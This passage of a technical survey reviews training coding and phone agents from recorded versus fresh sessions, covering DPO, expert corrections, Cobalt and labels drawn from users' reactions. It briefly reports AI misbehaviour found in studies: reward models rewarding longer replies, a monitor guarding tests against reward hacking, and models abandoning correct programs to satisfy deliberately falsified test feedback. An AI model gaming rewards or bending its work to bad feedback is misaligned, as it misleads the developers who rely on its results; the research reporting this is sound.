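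A limit on the average difference between the old and new policies also does little to prevent rare actions from becoming much more likely. Suppose the old policy runs a destructive command once in a billion choices and the new policy runs it once in a hundred. The command has become ten million times as likely, but the KL divergence between the policies is only about 0.15.

Pessimism is a second remedy. A pessimistic method ranks actions by a low estimate of their value, such as the bottom of a confidence interval, so an action with little evidence needs a very high success rate to rank first. Suppose the log holds 400 sessions in which the agent added a parameter to the date parser, with a 70% success rate, and 8 in which it used the office setting, with a 75% success rate. The approximate 95% lower bounds are 66% and 50%, so the method picks the parameter, the design the developer rejected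 in the date-parsing session. More sessions with the office setting might reverse the ranking, but an offline method can't collect them.

This caution can let developers guarantee, with high probability, that performance won't fall below a set level. Levine and colleagues describe methods that do this by searching for the policy with the best lower bound on performance. That guarantee is only as reliable as the bound, and a neural network's confidence can be wrong in exactly the unfamiliar cases where it matters. Song and colleagues cite a pessimistic method for learning from preferences that needs the log to cover only the best policy, but they describe it as computationally intractable at the scale of language models.

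Broader data can supply the missing evidence. In Iscan's system, showing the runner-up in 5% of requests would supply its missing rewards and keep its weights at 20 or below. But those requests would get a suggestion that the live formula ranks lower, and Iscan keeps the live choice fixed because experiments on working developers are risky. Small amounts of randomness also produce few examples of long sequences of alternative choices. If an agent picks a particular alternative 5% of the time, a sequence of three such picks appears in one session out of 8,000. Developers could collect the extra sessions in a sandbox instead, but that means running an agent again, which offline training was supposed to avoid.

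### The debate over preference training

Between 2023 and 2025, researchers debated whether language models need fresh samples to learn from preferences. Direct preference optimisation (DPO) trains directly on recorded pairs of replies, using the comparison loss introduced earlier with a frozen copy of the model as $\pi_{\text{ref}}$. The older approach trains a reward model on those pairs, then uses it to score new replies from the language model. In this debate, "online" means that the replies are fresh, even if all the human judgments are old.

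Because online and offline training start from the same judgments, early papers on DPO presented them as equivalent in theory. *Understanding the performance gap between online and offline alignment algorithms* (Tang, Guo and colleagues, 2024) tested this on four public datasets of summaries and chat replies, using a large preference model in place of human judges. The online and offline versions used the same loss, IPO, but differed in where the replies came from. At the same KL divergence from the starting model, the online version generally won more comparisons, and its best results were higher on all four datasets. Both versions got worse when training went too far. The online version's reward model became less accurate as the new replies moved away from its training data, so using new replies did not remove the problem of reward extrapolation.

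Tang and colleagues then tested whether online training did better simply because it saw more varied replies. They saved everything that an online run generated, shuffled it and trained an offline model on it. With IPO, the gap barely closed on most of the datasets, even though the offline model saw the same replies. With a simpler loss that imitates the better reply in each pair, the offline model did about as well as online training, so coverage explained most of the gap for that loss. Replies from a much stronger model didn't help offline training. Replies similar to the starting model's own worked better, and light shuffling did no harm, which suggests that replies can be somewhat out of date without losing their value.

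The online models wrote better replies than the offline models, even though they did no better than chance at identifying the preferred reply in recorded pairs. The offline models learned to identify it in 60 to 70% of pairs. The cloned driver similarly predicted steering well but drove off the road.

Song and colleagues explained in theory how DPO can fail. Suppose a prompt has three possible replies, and the reference model produces the first two half the time each and the third never. The recorded pairs therefore contain only the first two, and the ideal policy gives them probabilities of 0.6 and 0.4. Policies that give the three replies probabilities of 0.54, 0.36 and 0.10, or 0.06, 0.04 and 0.90, have the same DPO loss as the ideal policy, because the loss depends only on the ratio between the probabilities of the two recorded replies. DPO can therefore move probability to a reply that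 nobody has judged without increasing the loss. Online training samples from the current policy, so the third reply appears in the samples and the KL penalty applies to it.

Their analysis treats a whole reply $y$ to a prompt $x$ as one action and measures coverage by the smallest $C$ for which

$$\frac{\pi(y \mid x)}{\pi_{\text{ref}}(y \mid x)} \le C.$$

DPO needs this limit to hold for every possible policy (global coverage). Online training with a bounded reward model needs it only for policies within a certain KL divergence of the reference model (local coverage). In both cases, the shortfall from the best policy is at most proportional to $C\sqrt{\varepsilon}$, where $\varepsilon$ is the average squared error of the learned reward on the logged replies. Ignoring the constant factor, an $\varepsilon$ of 0.0001 gives a bound of 0.1 when $C$ is 10. When $C$ is 1,000, the bound is 10, which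 is useless if rewards run from 0 to 1. A real language model gives almost every string some tiny probability, so $C$ is usually finite but enormous.

The theory led to a fix called HyPO, which applies the DPO loss to recorded pairs and the KL penalty to fresh replies that nobody has scored. In a summarisation test with a 2.8-billion-parameter model, HyPO raised the win rate from 44.4% to 50.5% and cut the KL divergence from 69 to 49. Fresh replies were therefore useful even without scores, because they showed how far the policy had moved from the reference model. HyPO still fell short of full online training with a reward model.

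Lanchantin, Chen and colleagues (2025), in *Bridging Offline and Online Reinforcement Learning for LLMs*, compared offline training, online training and settings in between. They trained an 8-billion-parameter Llama model and varied $s$, the number of updates between refreshes of the copy of the model that writes the replies. With $s=1$, training is fully online. Offline training never refreshes the copy, so the starting model writes all the replies. The table gives accuracy on Math500, a set of mathematics problems, and two scores from AI judges for replies to general instructions. GRPO is an online method that compares several replies to the same prompt.

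| Training | Math500 (%) | AlpacaEval, GPT-4 judge (%) | ArenaHard, GPT-4o judge |
|---|---|---|---|
| None (starting model) | 47.4 | 27.3 | 27.8 |
| Offline DPO | 53.7 | 53.2 | 38.2 |
| DPO, $s=100$ | 58.9 | not reported | not reported |
| DPO, $s=10$ | 57.2 | 81.6 | 43.0 |
| DPO, $s=5$ | not reported | 78.7 | 49.8 |
| Online DPO, $s=1$ | 58.7 | 83.1 | 50.4 |
| GRPO | 58.1 | 75.2 | 54.3 |

In mathematics, offline training achieved a little over half of the online gain. A program checked the answers in every condition, so a better reward can't explain the difference. Refreshing the copy of the model that generates answers once every 100 updates ($s=100$) was enough to match fully online training, though the standard errors were more than one point. Training on general instructions required more frequent refreshes. Lanchantin and colleagues found $s=100$ too unstable to use for these tasks,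 and on ArenaHard even $s=10$ scored clearly below $s=5$.

The online runs also had problems. On mathematics, the model's outputs became much less varied during training. On general instructions, replies grew longer because the reward model gave longer replies higher scores, and the researchers had to correct for length when choosing which version of the model to keep.

These results make a strong case against training for long on replies from an earlier version of the model, but they don't show that every update needs new data.

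### From single replies to whole sessions

In all three preference studies, the model writes a single reply to a prompt, and a judge or a checker scores it. The model gets no tool responses partway through, and its reply doesn't change a repository. Lanchantin and colleagues suggest that occasional refreshes would suit agents, whose sessions take a long time to run, but they did not test any agents.

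The tolerance for old data may well be smaller in long sessions. If an update leaves the agent's choice unchanged on 99% of turns, about 26% of 30-turn sessions will still contain at least one different action, and everything after that action may differ too. Song and colleagues' limit also becomes harder to satisfy when a whole session is treated as a single action, because $C$ must then bound the session's importance weight, which was 808 in the earlier example of a deterministic policy. A refresh interval that is harmless for mathematics answers could be too long for repository work, and only a test on agents can determine the right interval.

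Fresh samples are also harder to collect for coding agents than for chat models. A reward model can score a new chat reply almost at once, while a new coding session needs a working copy of the repository and real tool output at every turn. Developers can reduce this work by reusing the opening turns of recorded sessions and generating and running only the next step. *COBALT* (Chen, Chen and colleagues, 2026) takes this approach for short programming problems.

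## How much does fresh interaction help software-engineering agents?

In two sets of experiments, coding agents solved about three to six percentage points more tasks when they learned from an expert's corrections to their own sessions than when they only imitated the expert's sessions. But acting in a repository did not guarantee improvement, as a 32-billion-parameter agent got worse after training on its own successful sessions.

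### Handing over partway through a task

In DAgger, the expert suggests one action in each state the learner reaches. Lauffer, in *Training Robust Multi-Turn LM Agents with On-Policy Expert Corrections*, gives two reasons why this is awkward for language-model agents. Tests can check a finished repair, but not a single suggested action. The expert also has to reprocess the session for each suggestion, because the learner's turns differ from the expert's, so every query takes a lot of computation.

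Lauffer and colleagues therefore had the expert take over only once per session. Their method, on-policy expert corrections, works as follows:

1. The model in training, called the student, starts a repair task in a sandbox.
2. At a turn chosen at random from the first 30, the program switches to the expert model. It keeps the history but rewrites the instructions and tool calls in the expert's format.
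3. The expert finishes the task.
4. The researchers discard the session if the tests fail, or if the student finished before the switch.
5. The student trains on the expert's turns.

If the student took the first $k$ turns, the training loss is

$$-\sum_{t>k}\log \pi_\theta(a_t \mid h_{t-1}, q).$$

The student's own turns stay in the history $h_{t-1}$, but the student is not trained to imitate them. Suppose the date-parsing agent wrongly identifies the spreadsheet library as the cause, breaks some tests and restores the file before the expert takes over. It then learns how to continue from that history without learning to repeat the false diagnosis.

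The method loses some of DAgger's advantages. After the switch, the expert controls the session, so the later states are not ones the student would reach alone. Lauffer and colleagues acknowledge that DAgger's theoretical guarantee does not apply. They also did not collect new corrections during training, so the student's opening turns in the data became outdated as the student changed.

### How far the student drifted

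Lauffer and colleagues examined whether coding agents trained to imitate an expert drift away from the expert's sessions. They picked 10 tasks at random from SWE-smith, a collection of repair tasks, and generated 50 rollouts per model. The expert was Claude 3.7 Sonnet, and the two students trained to imitate it had 7 and 32 billion parameters.

At each turn, an embedding model turned the whole history into a list of 4,096 numbers, so that similar texts produced similar lists. The researchers fitted a bell-shaped distribution to groups of 10 such lists and compared the student's distribution with the expert's. The standard formula for this comparison, the Fréchet distance, is

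$$d^2 = \lVert \mu_S-\mu_E\rVert^2 + \mathrm{Tr}\!\left(\Sigma_S+\Sigma_E-2(\Sigma_S\Sigma_E)^{1/2}\right).$$

Here $\mu_S$ and $\mu_E$ are the average lists for the student and the expert, and $\Sigma_S$ and $\Sigma_E$ describe how widely the lists spread around those averages. The distance dipped slightly until about turn 10, then rose, sharply until turn 30 and more slowly after that. The distance between different groups of expert sessions stayed very low throughout, so the increase did not come merely from sessions spreading out as they got longer.

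This is good evidence that the students' histories became different from the expert's, but weaker evidence that they became worse. An embedding can change because an agent reads the files in another order or writes longer explanations. Lauffer notes that the 7B and 32B students drifted by similar amounts, yet the 32B model solves more than twice as many benchmark tasks. Ten samples are also very few for estimating a spread in 4,096 dimensions, so the shape of the curve is more informative than its height. Lauffer and colleagues measured only cloned students, so their data do not show whether training on corrections reduced the drift.

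### What the corrections added

In the main test, the 32B student started from Qwen2.5-Coder and had already imitated 2,000 sessions by Claude 3.7 Sonnet. Claude also provided the expert corrections. The table gives the share of the 500 SWE-bench Verified tasks solved.

| Further training of the 32B student | Tasks solved (%) |
|---|---|
| None | 31.2 |
| 3,000 expert sessions | 36.0 |
| 961 corrected and 961 expert sessions | 39.0 |
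| 961 corrected and 2,000 expert sessions | 40.0 |
| Best mixture, without removing repetitive sessions | 36.4 |
| Best mixture, with the student's turns in the loss | 31.8 |

The model trained on the mixture of 1,922 sessions did better than one trained on 3,000 expert sessions. It solved 23 more tasks, a gain of 4.6 points, than a model trained on 2,000 expert sessions, a dataset closer in size to the mixture. The corrections and the expert sessions came from the same pool of training tasks, so new tasks do not explain the difference. A 7B student with a 32B open model as its expert also gained more from corrections than from cloning. Its score on SWE-bench Lite, another selection of GitHub issues, rose from 13.3% to 17.0%.

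In early experiments, a mixture of corrections and ordinary expert sessions worked better than either alone. One plausible reason is that a student still needs demonstrations of how to begin a task well, which a session that the expert joins at turn 20 doesn't provide.

It is less clear why the corrections worked. They put the student's own mistakes into the training histories, but they also made those histories more varied. To separate the two effects, researchers could have the expert finish sessions started by another weak model. If those sessions helped just as much, the benefit would not depend on the mistakes being the student's own.

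A smaller analysis leaves the question open. Lauffer and colleagues split the corrected sessions by when the expert took over and trained a model on each group, with an equal number of expert sessions added. The models scored 31.0% for handovers in turns 0 to 6, 32.4% for turns 7 to 15, and 32.6% for turns 16 to 30. The researchers conclude that later handovers help more, but the highest and lowest scores differ by eight tasks, and the student had scored 31.2% before any of this training.

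They also used GPT-5 to classify failures. Of the unsolved tasks in which the agent never submitted a patch, it attributed 58.0% to loops before training, 50.0% after training on 3,000 expert sessions, and 53.7% after training on the best mixture. If the corrections had taught the student to escape loops, the last figure should have been clearly below 50.0%.

### Why an agent's own successes made it worse

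The student could also generate whole sessions by itself. Lauffer and colleagues ran the 32B student three times over the training tasks, where it succeeded in 36% of attempts, and trained it on the sessions that passed the tests. Its benchmark score fell sharply, even though these sessions all ended in a working repair and had no covariate shift, since every state came from the student. The same training made little difference to the 7B student.

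A filter based on tests keeps bad steps along with good ones. In the earlier example, the student searched for a bug for 29 turns before an expert fixed it. It kept opening the same few files in 50-line pieces and starting again when it reached the end. The session passed the tests, so counting the student's turns in the loss would train the model to imitate that aimless reading. Including such turns cut the best 32B score from 40.0% to 31.8%, which removed almost all the benefit of training.

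Repeated actions are especially harmful because each one adds another term to the loss. Lauffer and colleagues removed any session with the same action three times in a row or at least 20 consecutive file-reading commands. In the 32B experiment, this filter removed only 45 sessions, under 4% of the set, but leaving them in lowered the score by 3.6 points. Without the filter, the 7B student fell to 11%, below its starting score.

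Repetition can't be the whole explanation, because the 32B model got worse even after the researchers applied this filter to the student's own sessions. Less obvious habits, such as opening irrelevant files, would pass both the filter and the tests. The student may also have lost some of what it had learned from Claude as it trained on weaker examples.

Lauffer and colleagues describe this training as comparable to reinforcement learning, but it raises the probability of everything in a successful session and ignores failed ones. Reinforcement learning can compare successful and failed attempts at the same task and lower the probability of actions that appear mostly in the failures. The result therefore suggests caution about training an agent to imitate its own successes, but it doesn't show how well the agent would learn from a reward that also penalised its mistakes.

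### Advice at every turn

Li and colleagues stayed closer to the original DAgger. Their students were Qwen3 models with 4 and 8 billion parameters, and the teacher was Qwen3-Coder-30B, a larger model from the same family. They trained on tasks from SWE-Gym, a collection of GitHub issues with tests, and set aside 100 of its tasks for evaluation.

At every turn, the teacher proposed an action, and a random draw decided whether the program executed that action or the student's. The student trained on the teacher's proposal either way. In the date-parsing session, the teacher might propose reading the date parser while the student chose to edit the code that loads spreadsheets. If the draw selected the student's action, the next turn would start from the unwanted edit, and the teacher would propose what to do about it.

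Training ran for five rounds of 512 tasks each. The teacher took all the turns in the first round, 80% in the second and 60% in the last three, so the student never controlled more than 40% of turns. Even at that rate, the chance that it would control all of a given 10-turn stretch was $0.4^{10}$, or about 1 in 10,000. The student would almost never carry out a 29-turn search like the one described above. It trained on states just after its own mistakes, but rarely on states that follow a long series of them.

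In one variant, the student took between 0 and 40 opening turns before the teacher finished the session. This handover comes from AggreVaTe, but the variant doesn't use its estimates of future harm. The variant also resembles the method of Lauffer and colleagues. One difference is that the teacher also proposed actions during the student's turns, and the student trained on those too.

Li and colleagues compared both versions with cloning, with GRPO and with on-policy distillation. In on-policy distillation, the student acts alone, and the teacher rates what the student wrote by how probable it finds each token. An action $a$ in state $s$ gets the weight

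$$w(s,a) = \log \pi_{\text{teacher}}(a \mid s) - \log \pi_\theta(a \mid s).$$

If the student gave a token a probability of 0.5 and the teacher gives it 0.05, the weight is about −2.3, and training makes the token less likely. This provides feedback on every token the student writes, in states the student itself reached. But it rates only those tokens, so a student that never runs the failing test gets no example of doing so. It also requires the teacher's token probabilities, which most commercial services don't provide, while both correction methods need only the teacher's text.

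The table shows the results on SWE-bench Verified.

| Method | Who acts while collecting data | What the student learns from | 4B (%) | 8B (%) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Starting model | | | 11.2 | 7.7 |
| GRPO | Student | Test results, compared across eight attempts | 11.6 | 8.2 |
| Cloning | Teacher | Teacher's actions in passing sessions | 22.9 | 23.4 |
| On-policy distillation | Student | Teacher's rating of the student's tokens | 23.4 | 26.2 |
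| One handover | Student, then teacher | Teacher's action at every turn | 24.5 | 27.3 |
| DAgger-style | Either, at random each turn | Teacher's action at every turn | 27.3 | 29.8 |

The DAgger-style students beat those trained with on-policy distillation by 3.9 points at 4B and 3.6 points at 8B. On the 100 reserved SWE-Gym tasks, they solved one more task at 4B and three more at 8B.

The comparison with on-policy distillation is fairly well controlled, because both methods used five rounds of 512 tasks and the same optimisation settings. However, distillation probably had less to learn from in early rounds, because the untrained 4B model submitted a patch on only about half of the benchmark tasks and the researchers dropped training sessions without a valid submission. After about 3,000 training samples, the 4B DAgger-style student solved 20 of 100 benchmark tasks, against 13 for distillation.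 The teacher's turns kept early sessions productive while the student was still too weak to finish them.

The margin over cloning is harder to interpret. For cloning, the teacher attempted all 2,338 training tasks, and the researchers kept only the 684 sessions that passed the tests. For the DAgger-style method, they collected 2,560 sessions and kept all that ended with a valid patch, whether or not it passed. The teacher did a similar amount of work for each method, but the DAgger-style student probably learned from many more sessions. When the methods were compared at equal numbers of training samples, the cloned 4B student peaked at 20 out of 100 tasks and then fell to 19, while the DAgger-style student reached 26. This supports an advantage for the mixed sessions, although also testing cloning on the teacher's unsuccessful sessions would make the case stronger.

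GRPO barely improved either student, even though every session was fresh. It learns from differences between attempts at the same task, but an agent that solves a task 5% of the time will fail all eight attempts about 66% of the time, leaving no differences to learn from. Li and colleagues used a subset of 293 moderately difficult tasks to limit this problem. The GRPO result is not a fair measure of what reinforcement learning can do, because the other methods trained on a much larger set, but it shows how little a weak agent may gain from acting without guidance.

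Li and colleagues also measured drift as the KL divergence between the student's and teacher's choices in states the student reached. They ran the 4B student once on each of 100 tasks. With cloning, the divergence fell from about 0.27 to 0.10, then rose to 0.126 as training continued. With either correction method, it fell to about 0.10 and stayed there.

This measure relates more directly to covariate shift than embedding distance does, because it compares what the two models would do next from the same history. The late rise under cloning fits the theory that expert sessions fail to prepare the student for the states it reaches itself. It could also come from overfitting, since the cloned student trained repeatedly on a small set of sessions. Measuring the same divergence in the teacher's states on new tasks would help distinguish these explanations, because overfitting should raise it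 there too.

Both methods need a better model to learn from. In Li and colleagues' experiment, the teacher alone solved only about 29% of the training tasks, so many of its proposals came from sessions that would have failed. When Lauffer and colleagues added 2,476 harder tasks, sessions that Claude finished passed only 12% of the time, compared with 62.3% on the original set. A developer training the strongest available agent has no stronger model to use as a teacher. Lauffer and colleagues suggest that human experts, hints or extra computation could replace the teacher, but did not test these alternatives.

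### Reading the SWE-bench Verified scores

These margins all amount to a small number of tasks. The 32B mixture beat 3,000 expert sessions by 15 tasks out of 500. Li and colleagues could run only 466 of the tasks, and their leads over distillation were about 18 tasks at 4B and 17 at 8B. If two equally good agents got different results on 100 tasks, chance alone would typically put one ahead by about 10. Both papers report a single score per method, so the variation between training runs is also unknown.

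No single margin is therefore decisive, but corrections beat cloning for all four students, with two agent programs and three experts.

Scores from separate papers are less comparable. Lauffer and colleagues measured 36.4% for SWE-smith-LM-32B, while its developers had reported 40.2%. That 3.8-point difference is about as large as the gain from adding corrections.

The benchmark has also lost much of its credibility. In February 2026, OpenAI published an audit of 138 tasks that models often failed. At least 59.4% of these tasks had tests that rejected correct solutions. The audit also found that frontier models had seen some of the benchmark's problems during training. Epoch AI, a research organisation that tracks AI progress, rated the benchmark "Flawed" in September 2026 on its page *SWE-bench Verified*.

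These faults weaken claims about the best agents more than they weaken the comparisons here. Faulty tests in about 82 tasks limit a very strong agent's score, but the trained students scored 40% or below. Prior exposure to the problems would raise a score without better coding, but the students in each comparison started from the same model, and their additional training used other tasks. The differences between methods can therefore still be informative even if the absolute scores aren't. The students had at most 32 billion parameters, so their results don't establish how well the strongest current agents repair code. A stronger agent may make fewer early mistakes, leaving less to correct, or it may attempt longer tasks, in which each mistake can affect more of the later work.

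### New actions from recorded states

In the studies so far, fresh sessions supplied states missing from the logs. Chen and colleagues' method, Cobalt, instead keeps the recorded states and collects new actions.

Chen and colleagues used programming-contest problems. At each turn, the model submitted a complete program, saw one failed test, and tried again. For each problem, a reference model produced 16 sessions of up to three turns. The researchers kept sessions with at least one correct program, removed problems that were too easy, and cut the remaining sessions into partial histories. They then trained a model to write the next program from each history, and rewarded it according to the share of hidden tests that program passed.

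The histories are offline, but the actions and their rewards are new. Training needs no further multi-turn sessions, and all the single-step attempts can run in parallel. The paper estimates about 17 seconds per training example on four GPUs, compared with 27 seconds on eight GPUs for an online method. That estimate leaves out the time needed to collect the original sessions and relies on timings read from another paper's chart.

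On LiveCodeBench, a set of 175 recent problems, Cobalt raised the share solved by one 8B model from 22.7% to 31.7%, and by another from 32.3% to 38.5%. In both cases the recorded histories came from a further-trained version of the model, so they did not have to match the learner exactly. When given 572 histories from validation problems, a trained model wrote next programs with a hidden-test pass rate of 25.1%, compared with 12.9% for the recorded programs.

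Chen and colleagues also compared Cobalt with published results for two online methods that used the same base model. After three revisions, Cobalt solved 34.9% of the LiveCodeBench problems, while the online methods solved 30.5% and 33.1%. The training problems and settings differed, and the researchers don't treat the comparison as controlled. *Bridging Online and Offline RL* originally claimed in its abstract that Cobalt outperformed the two methods, but the revised abstract claims only that it matches them.

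Contest problems suit this approach because the model can replace a bad program on its next turn, a property Chen and colleagues call one-step recoverability. In a repository, an agent may need several turns to undo a wrong edit, find the right file and run the tests. Cobalt rewards only the immediate result of an action, so it would give no credit for reading a file that makes a repair possible ten turns later.

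The method's theoretical guarantee also weakens as sessions get longer. It bounds the loss from using recorded states by a multiple of $T\sqrt{\eta}$, where $T$ is the number of turns and $\eta$ is the largest KL divergence allowed between the new model and the reference model in any state. Ignoring the constant factor, an $\eta$ of 0.01 gives a bound of 0.3 for three turns and 3 for thirty. The average reward per turn can't exceed 1, so the bound for thirty turns is uninformative.

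Even on contest problems, Cobalt helped less when few of the recorded sessions included a correct program. It raised one model's success rate from 30.1% to 57.4% on problems where more than a quarter but at most half of the reference model's sessions included one. On problems where fewer than a quarter did, the rate rose only from 2.1% to 7.9%.

Reusing histories also let Chen and colleagues change the recorded feedback and see how the model responded to false information. They swapped the expected outputs of two tests, so that a correct program would appear to fail. Models often abandoned correct programs to satisfy the false tests, and Cobalt's ordinary training made this worse. For the stronger 8B model, GPT-5 counted 229 such edits before training and 855 afterwards. Adding histories with false feedback to the training data reduced the count to 85. The researchers produced these histories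 by running old programs against the altered tests, without generating new sessions. The added histories slightly lowered that model's score on LiveCodeBench, possibly because the model had also become less likely to act on correct feedback.

### Replayed and executed actions on phones

None of the coding studies compares replay with live execution while keeping the learning algorithm fixed. The *BlueLM-GUI Technical Report* (vivo AI Lab, 2026) makes that comparison for an agent that operates phone apps by looking at the screen and tapping or typing.

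Two versions of an agent started from the same fine-tuned model, which completed 74.9% of tasks on the laboratory's own benchmark. One trained with GRPO on sessions collected in advance, and its score fell to 73.9%. The other also trained with GRPO, but it acted on phones and emulators and learned from the resulting screens, and its score rose to 82.0%.

Replay cannot show what is behind a button that the recorded agent never tapped, just as coding logs cannot show the results of actions that were never tried. An agent using the live app sees the screen that each tap opens, including any error it causes, and can practise recovering from mistakes.

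The eight-point difference suggests that execution can matter a great deal, but the experiment doesn't completely isolate its effect. vivo AI Lab gives no error bars for this comparison and does not say whether the two versions trained on equal amounts of data. It also applied an online algorithm to old sessions, and a method designed for offline data, with a safeguard against untried actions, might have done better. The phones ran real apps with live network connections, but the instructions came from a prepared set of tasks, so the agent did not learn from people's reactions to its work.

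Live training also depended on accurate scoring. In a separate experiment on a harder version of the benchmark, the laboratory changed how an AI judge decided whether an agent had succeeded. The judge checked a list of conditions against specific screens, five times per session, instead of giving one overall verdict. Both agents trained on live devices, but the one scored with the checklist reached 77.4%, compared with 72.5% for the one scored with a single verdict.

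## What can be learned from recorded sessions with real users?

When a developer tells a coding agent to undo an edit, the log records that the person who wanted the work rejected it. Two studies from 2026 used such reactions as training signals, and both improved benchmark results without collecting new feedback. However, most replies don't evaluate the edits. A developer who quietly rewrites the agent's code or gives up on it leaves little for a model to learn from.

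### How a judge model labels each reply

*The Verification Horizon* treats the user as one of several sources of reward, alongside tests guarded by a reward-hacking monitor and a judge that operates web pages. Its user conversations came from senior software engineers at Alibaba, the Qwen Team's parent company, who used a coding assistant in their daily work. The researchers removed the assistant's reasoning, long tool outputs and system instructions before a judge model, Qwen-Plus, labelled each conversation round by round. A round is one user message and the assistant's complete response.

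The judge labels the polarity of every user message as positive, negative or neutral. Polarity describes what the user thought of the previous response, so the opening request is always neutral. The judge also records how confident it is, whether the user stated the view or only implied it, the reason for any rejection, and whether the user accepted a later correction. It has to cite the user's words as evidence and choose neutral when the message is ambiguous.

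"Okay, next let's test Scenario B" has neutral polarity, because "okay" only moves the conversation along. An error message that the user pasted after running the assistant's code is negative by default. A separate field records whether the user's verdict was reasonable. If a user approves a recursive function that never stops, the polarity is positive but the verdict is marked unreasonable, so developers know not to use the function as a good example.

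The dataset has 125,528 trajectories and 535,737 labelled rounds. Excluding the opening requests, 76.6% of the labels are neutral, 20.0% are negative (roughly 82,000 rejections) and 3.5% are positive (roughly 14,000 approvals). Code that didn't work accounts for 56.6% of the rejections and misunderstood requests for 21.1%. The rest concern omissions, unrequested actions, slowness and poor presentation.

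The Qwen Team offers two pieces of evidence that the labels are reliable, but both depend on the judge. Users rejected 60.8% of rounds in sessions that the judge labeled failures and 7.6% in those it labeled successes. But the judge labeled both the rejections and the session outcomes in a single reading, so the labels could agree even where it misread the conversation. The judge also rated 98.9% of users' verdicts as reasonable, but it saw only summaries of the tool calls and did not run any code.

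### Turning the labels into a loss

The simplest way to use the labels is to change how much each token counts in ordinary imitation. The reweighted loss is

$$-\mathbb{E}_t\big[w(p_t)\,\log \pi_\theta(y_t \mid x, y_{<t})\big].$$

Here $x$ is the preceding context, $y_t$ is the token at position $t$ of the response, $y_{<t}$ are the tokens before it, and $p_t$ is the label of the response containing that token. $\mathbb{E}_t$ averages over all token positions. The weight $w$ is 1.2 for positive tokens, 1.0 for neutral ones and 0.8 for negative ones.

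A weight of 0.8 still trains the model to imitate a response that the user rejected, only less strongly. To push the model away from such responses, the Qwen Team adapted KTO, a preference method that doesn't need matched pairs of good and bad replies. Their version, Span-KTO, works on spans. A span $S_k$ is an unbroken run of tokens with the same label, and in practice it is the agent's whole response to one request. Each positive or negative span gets the score

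$$r(S_k) = \sum_{t \in S_k}\big[\log \pi_\theta(y_t \mid x, y_{<t}) - \log \pi_{\mathrm{ref}}(y_t \mid x, y_{<t})\big],$$

which is above zero if the model now finds the span more probable than the frozen starting model $\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}$ does. The loss for the span is

$$\ell(S_k) = \begin{cases} -\lambda_w\,\sigma\big(\beta\,(r(S_k) - z_{\mathrm{ref}})\big) & \text{if the label is positive,} \\ -\lambda_l\,\sigma\big(-\beta\,(r(S_k) - z_{\mathrm{ref}})\big) & \text{if the label is negative.} \end{cases}$$

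The reference point $z_{\mathrm{ref}}$ is a running average of recent span scores, which lets training compare each span with typical ones instead of with a paired span. The constants $\lambda_w$ and $\lambda_l$ weight the positive and negative spans, while $\beta$ and $\sigma$ have the same meaning as in DPO. This part of the loss excludes neutral tokens, which the model imitates in the ordinary way, at full weight.

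Take a slightly longer version of the date-parsing session, with response lengths invented for the purpose.

| Agent's response | Tokens | Developer's next message | Label | Effect of Span-KTO |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Adds a parameter to the date parser | 5,000 | Objects and asks for the office setting | Negative | Less probable |
| Uses the office setting | 2,000 | Gives thanks, then asks which tests cover the parser | Positive | More probable |
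| Lists the tests | 300 | Asks for a changelog entry | Neutral | Imitated as usual |

Under the reweighted loss, the rejected response counts as 4,000 tokens and the accepted one as 2,400, so the model still trains more on the design that the developer rejected.

This example of Span-KTO uses a $\beta$ of 0.01, the best value in the Qwen Team's tests, and sets both $\lambda$ weights to 1. The rejected response has a score of 40, the accepted one has a score of −20, and the average score, $z_{\mathrm{ref}}$, is 10. Each response then has a loss of $-\sigma(-0.3)$, or about −0.43. If training makes the rejected response less probable and the accepted one more probable, moving their scores to −40 and 60, the average stays at 10 and each loss falls to $-\sigma(0.5)$, or about −0.62.

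The negative label covers the whole response, so Span-KTO also makes the useful steps less probable, such as finding the right file and writing a test that reproduced the bug. The label itself is also debatable. The judge is instructed to label the rejection of a finished solution as negative, but its instructions include an example in which a user asks for a different login method and the right label is neutral, because the user had not specified a method before. The developer in the date-parsing session had not mentioned the office setting before objecting, so a neutral label would be defensible too. The judge's choice determines whether training discourages the extra parameter or teaches it.

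### What the labels added

The table compares the two methods that use the labels with plain fine-tuning on the conversations. The average covers the SWE-bench Verified, Pro and Multilingual test sets. OctoBench tests whether an agent follows the instructions of the program that runs it.

| Training | SWE-bench Verified (%) | Average of three SWE-bench sets (%) | OctoBench (%) |
|---|---|---|---|
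| Plain imitation | 54.2 | 41.8 | 62.3 |
| Reweighted imitation | 55.2 | 44.4 | 67.0 |
| Span-KTO | 59.8 | 47.8 | 67.4 |

Span-KTO scored 28.1% on Aone-bench, an internal software-engineering benchmark, compared with 14.8% for plain imitation. An AI judge also compared the two agents' behavior on SWE-bench Verified. The largest differences were on unsolved tasks, where the Span-KTO agent scored 34.5% higher on efficiency and 26.5% higher on communication. Users would probably value this, since an agent that fails quickly and explains the problem wastes less of their time.

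Discarding the rejected responses by setting the negative weight to zero lowered the three-benchmark average from 41.8% to 37.2%. Dropping whole sessions that had failed or that users had abandoned brought no significant gain. The Qwen Team concludes that rejected responses still contain useful material, which fits the date-parsing example. This can't be the full explanation, because halving the weight produced a lower score (35.1%) than removing the responses entirely, while a weight of 0.8 produced the best score.

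Span-KTO was also sensitive to its settings. With $\beta$ at 0.02 instead of 0.01, its average fell to 43.8%, below that of the reweighted loss. The published comparison uses each method's best checkpoint, which favours methods that the researchers tried with several settings.

Because all three methods learned from the same kind of conversations, the results are good evidence that the labels were useful, but they don't show how much of the benefit came from users. Qwen-Plus might have given similar labels without seeing the user's reply, and training on those labels would have tested this. The comparison also leaves out the starting model, so it can't show whether plain imitation of the conversations helped or hurt.

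### Predicting which code survives

A user's words are only one sign of whether a session went well. Another is what happened to the code, which Wang, Chen and colleagues (2026) examined in *A Rubric-Supervised Critic from Sparse Real-World Outcomes*. They divided 38,241 conversations with agents built on OpenHands, a platform for coding agents, into 151,837 segments. Each segment runs from a user's request until the agent reports that it has finished.

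They used two outcome proxies. Pull-request merge records whether developers accepted the proposed change to which a segment contributed. Code survival measures how much of the segment's own code remained in it:

$$\text{survival} = \frac{\text{lines from the segment that remain in the final merged change}}{\text{all lines the segment added or modified}}.$$

If the extra-parameter version of the date parser added 40 lines and 10 remained after the developer's objection, its survival is 0.25. If all 12 lines of the office-setting version remained, its survival is 1. The merge proxy counts both segments as successes because they belong to the same pull request.

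About 6% of segments have a merge label and 4% have a survival label, partly because the researchers labelled a segment only when the tool output clearly showed which commits were made in it.

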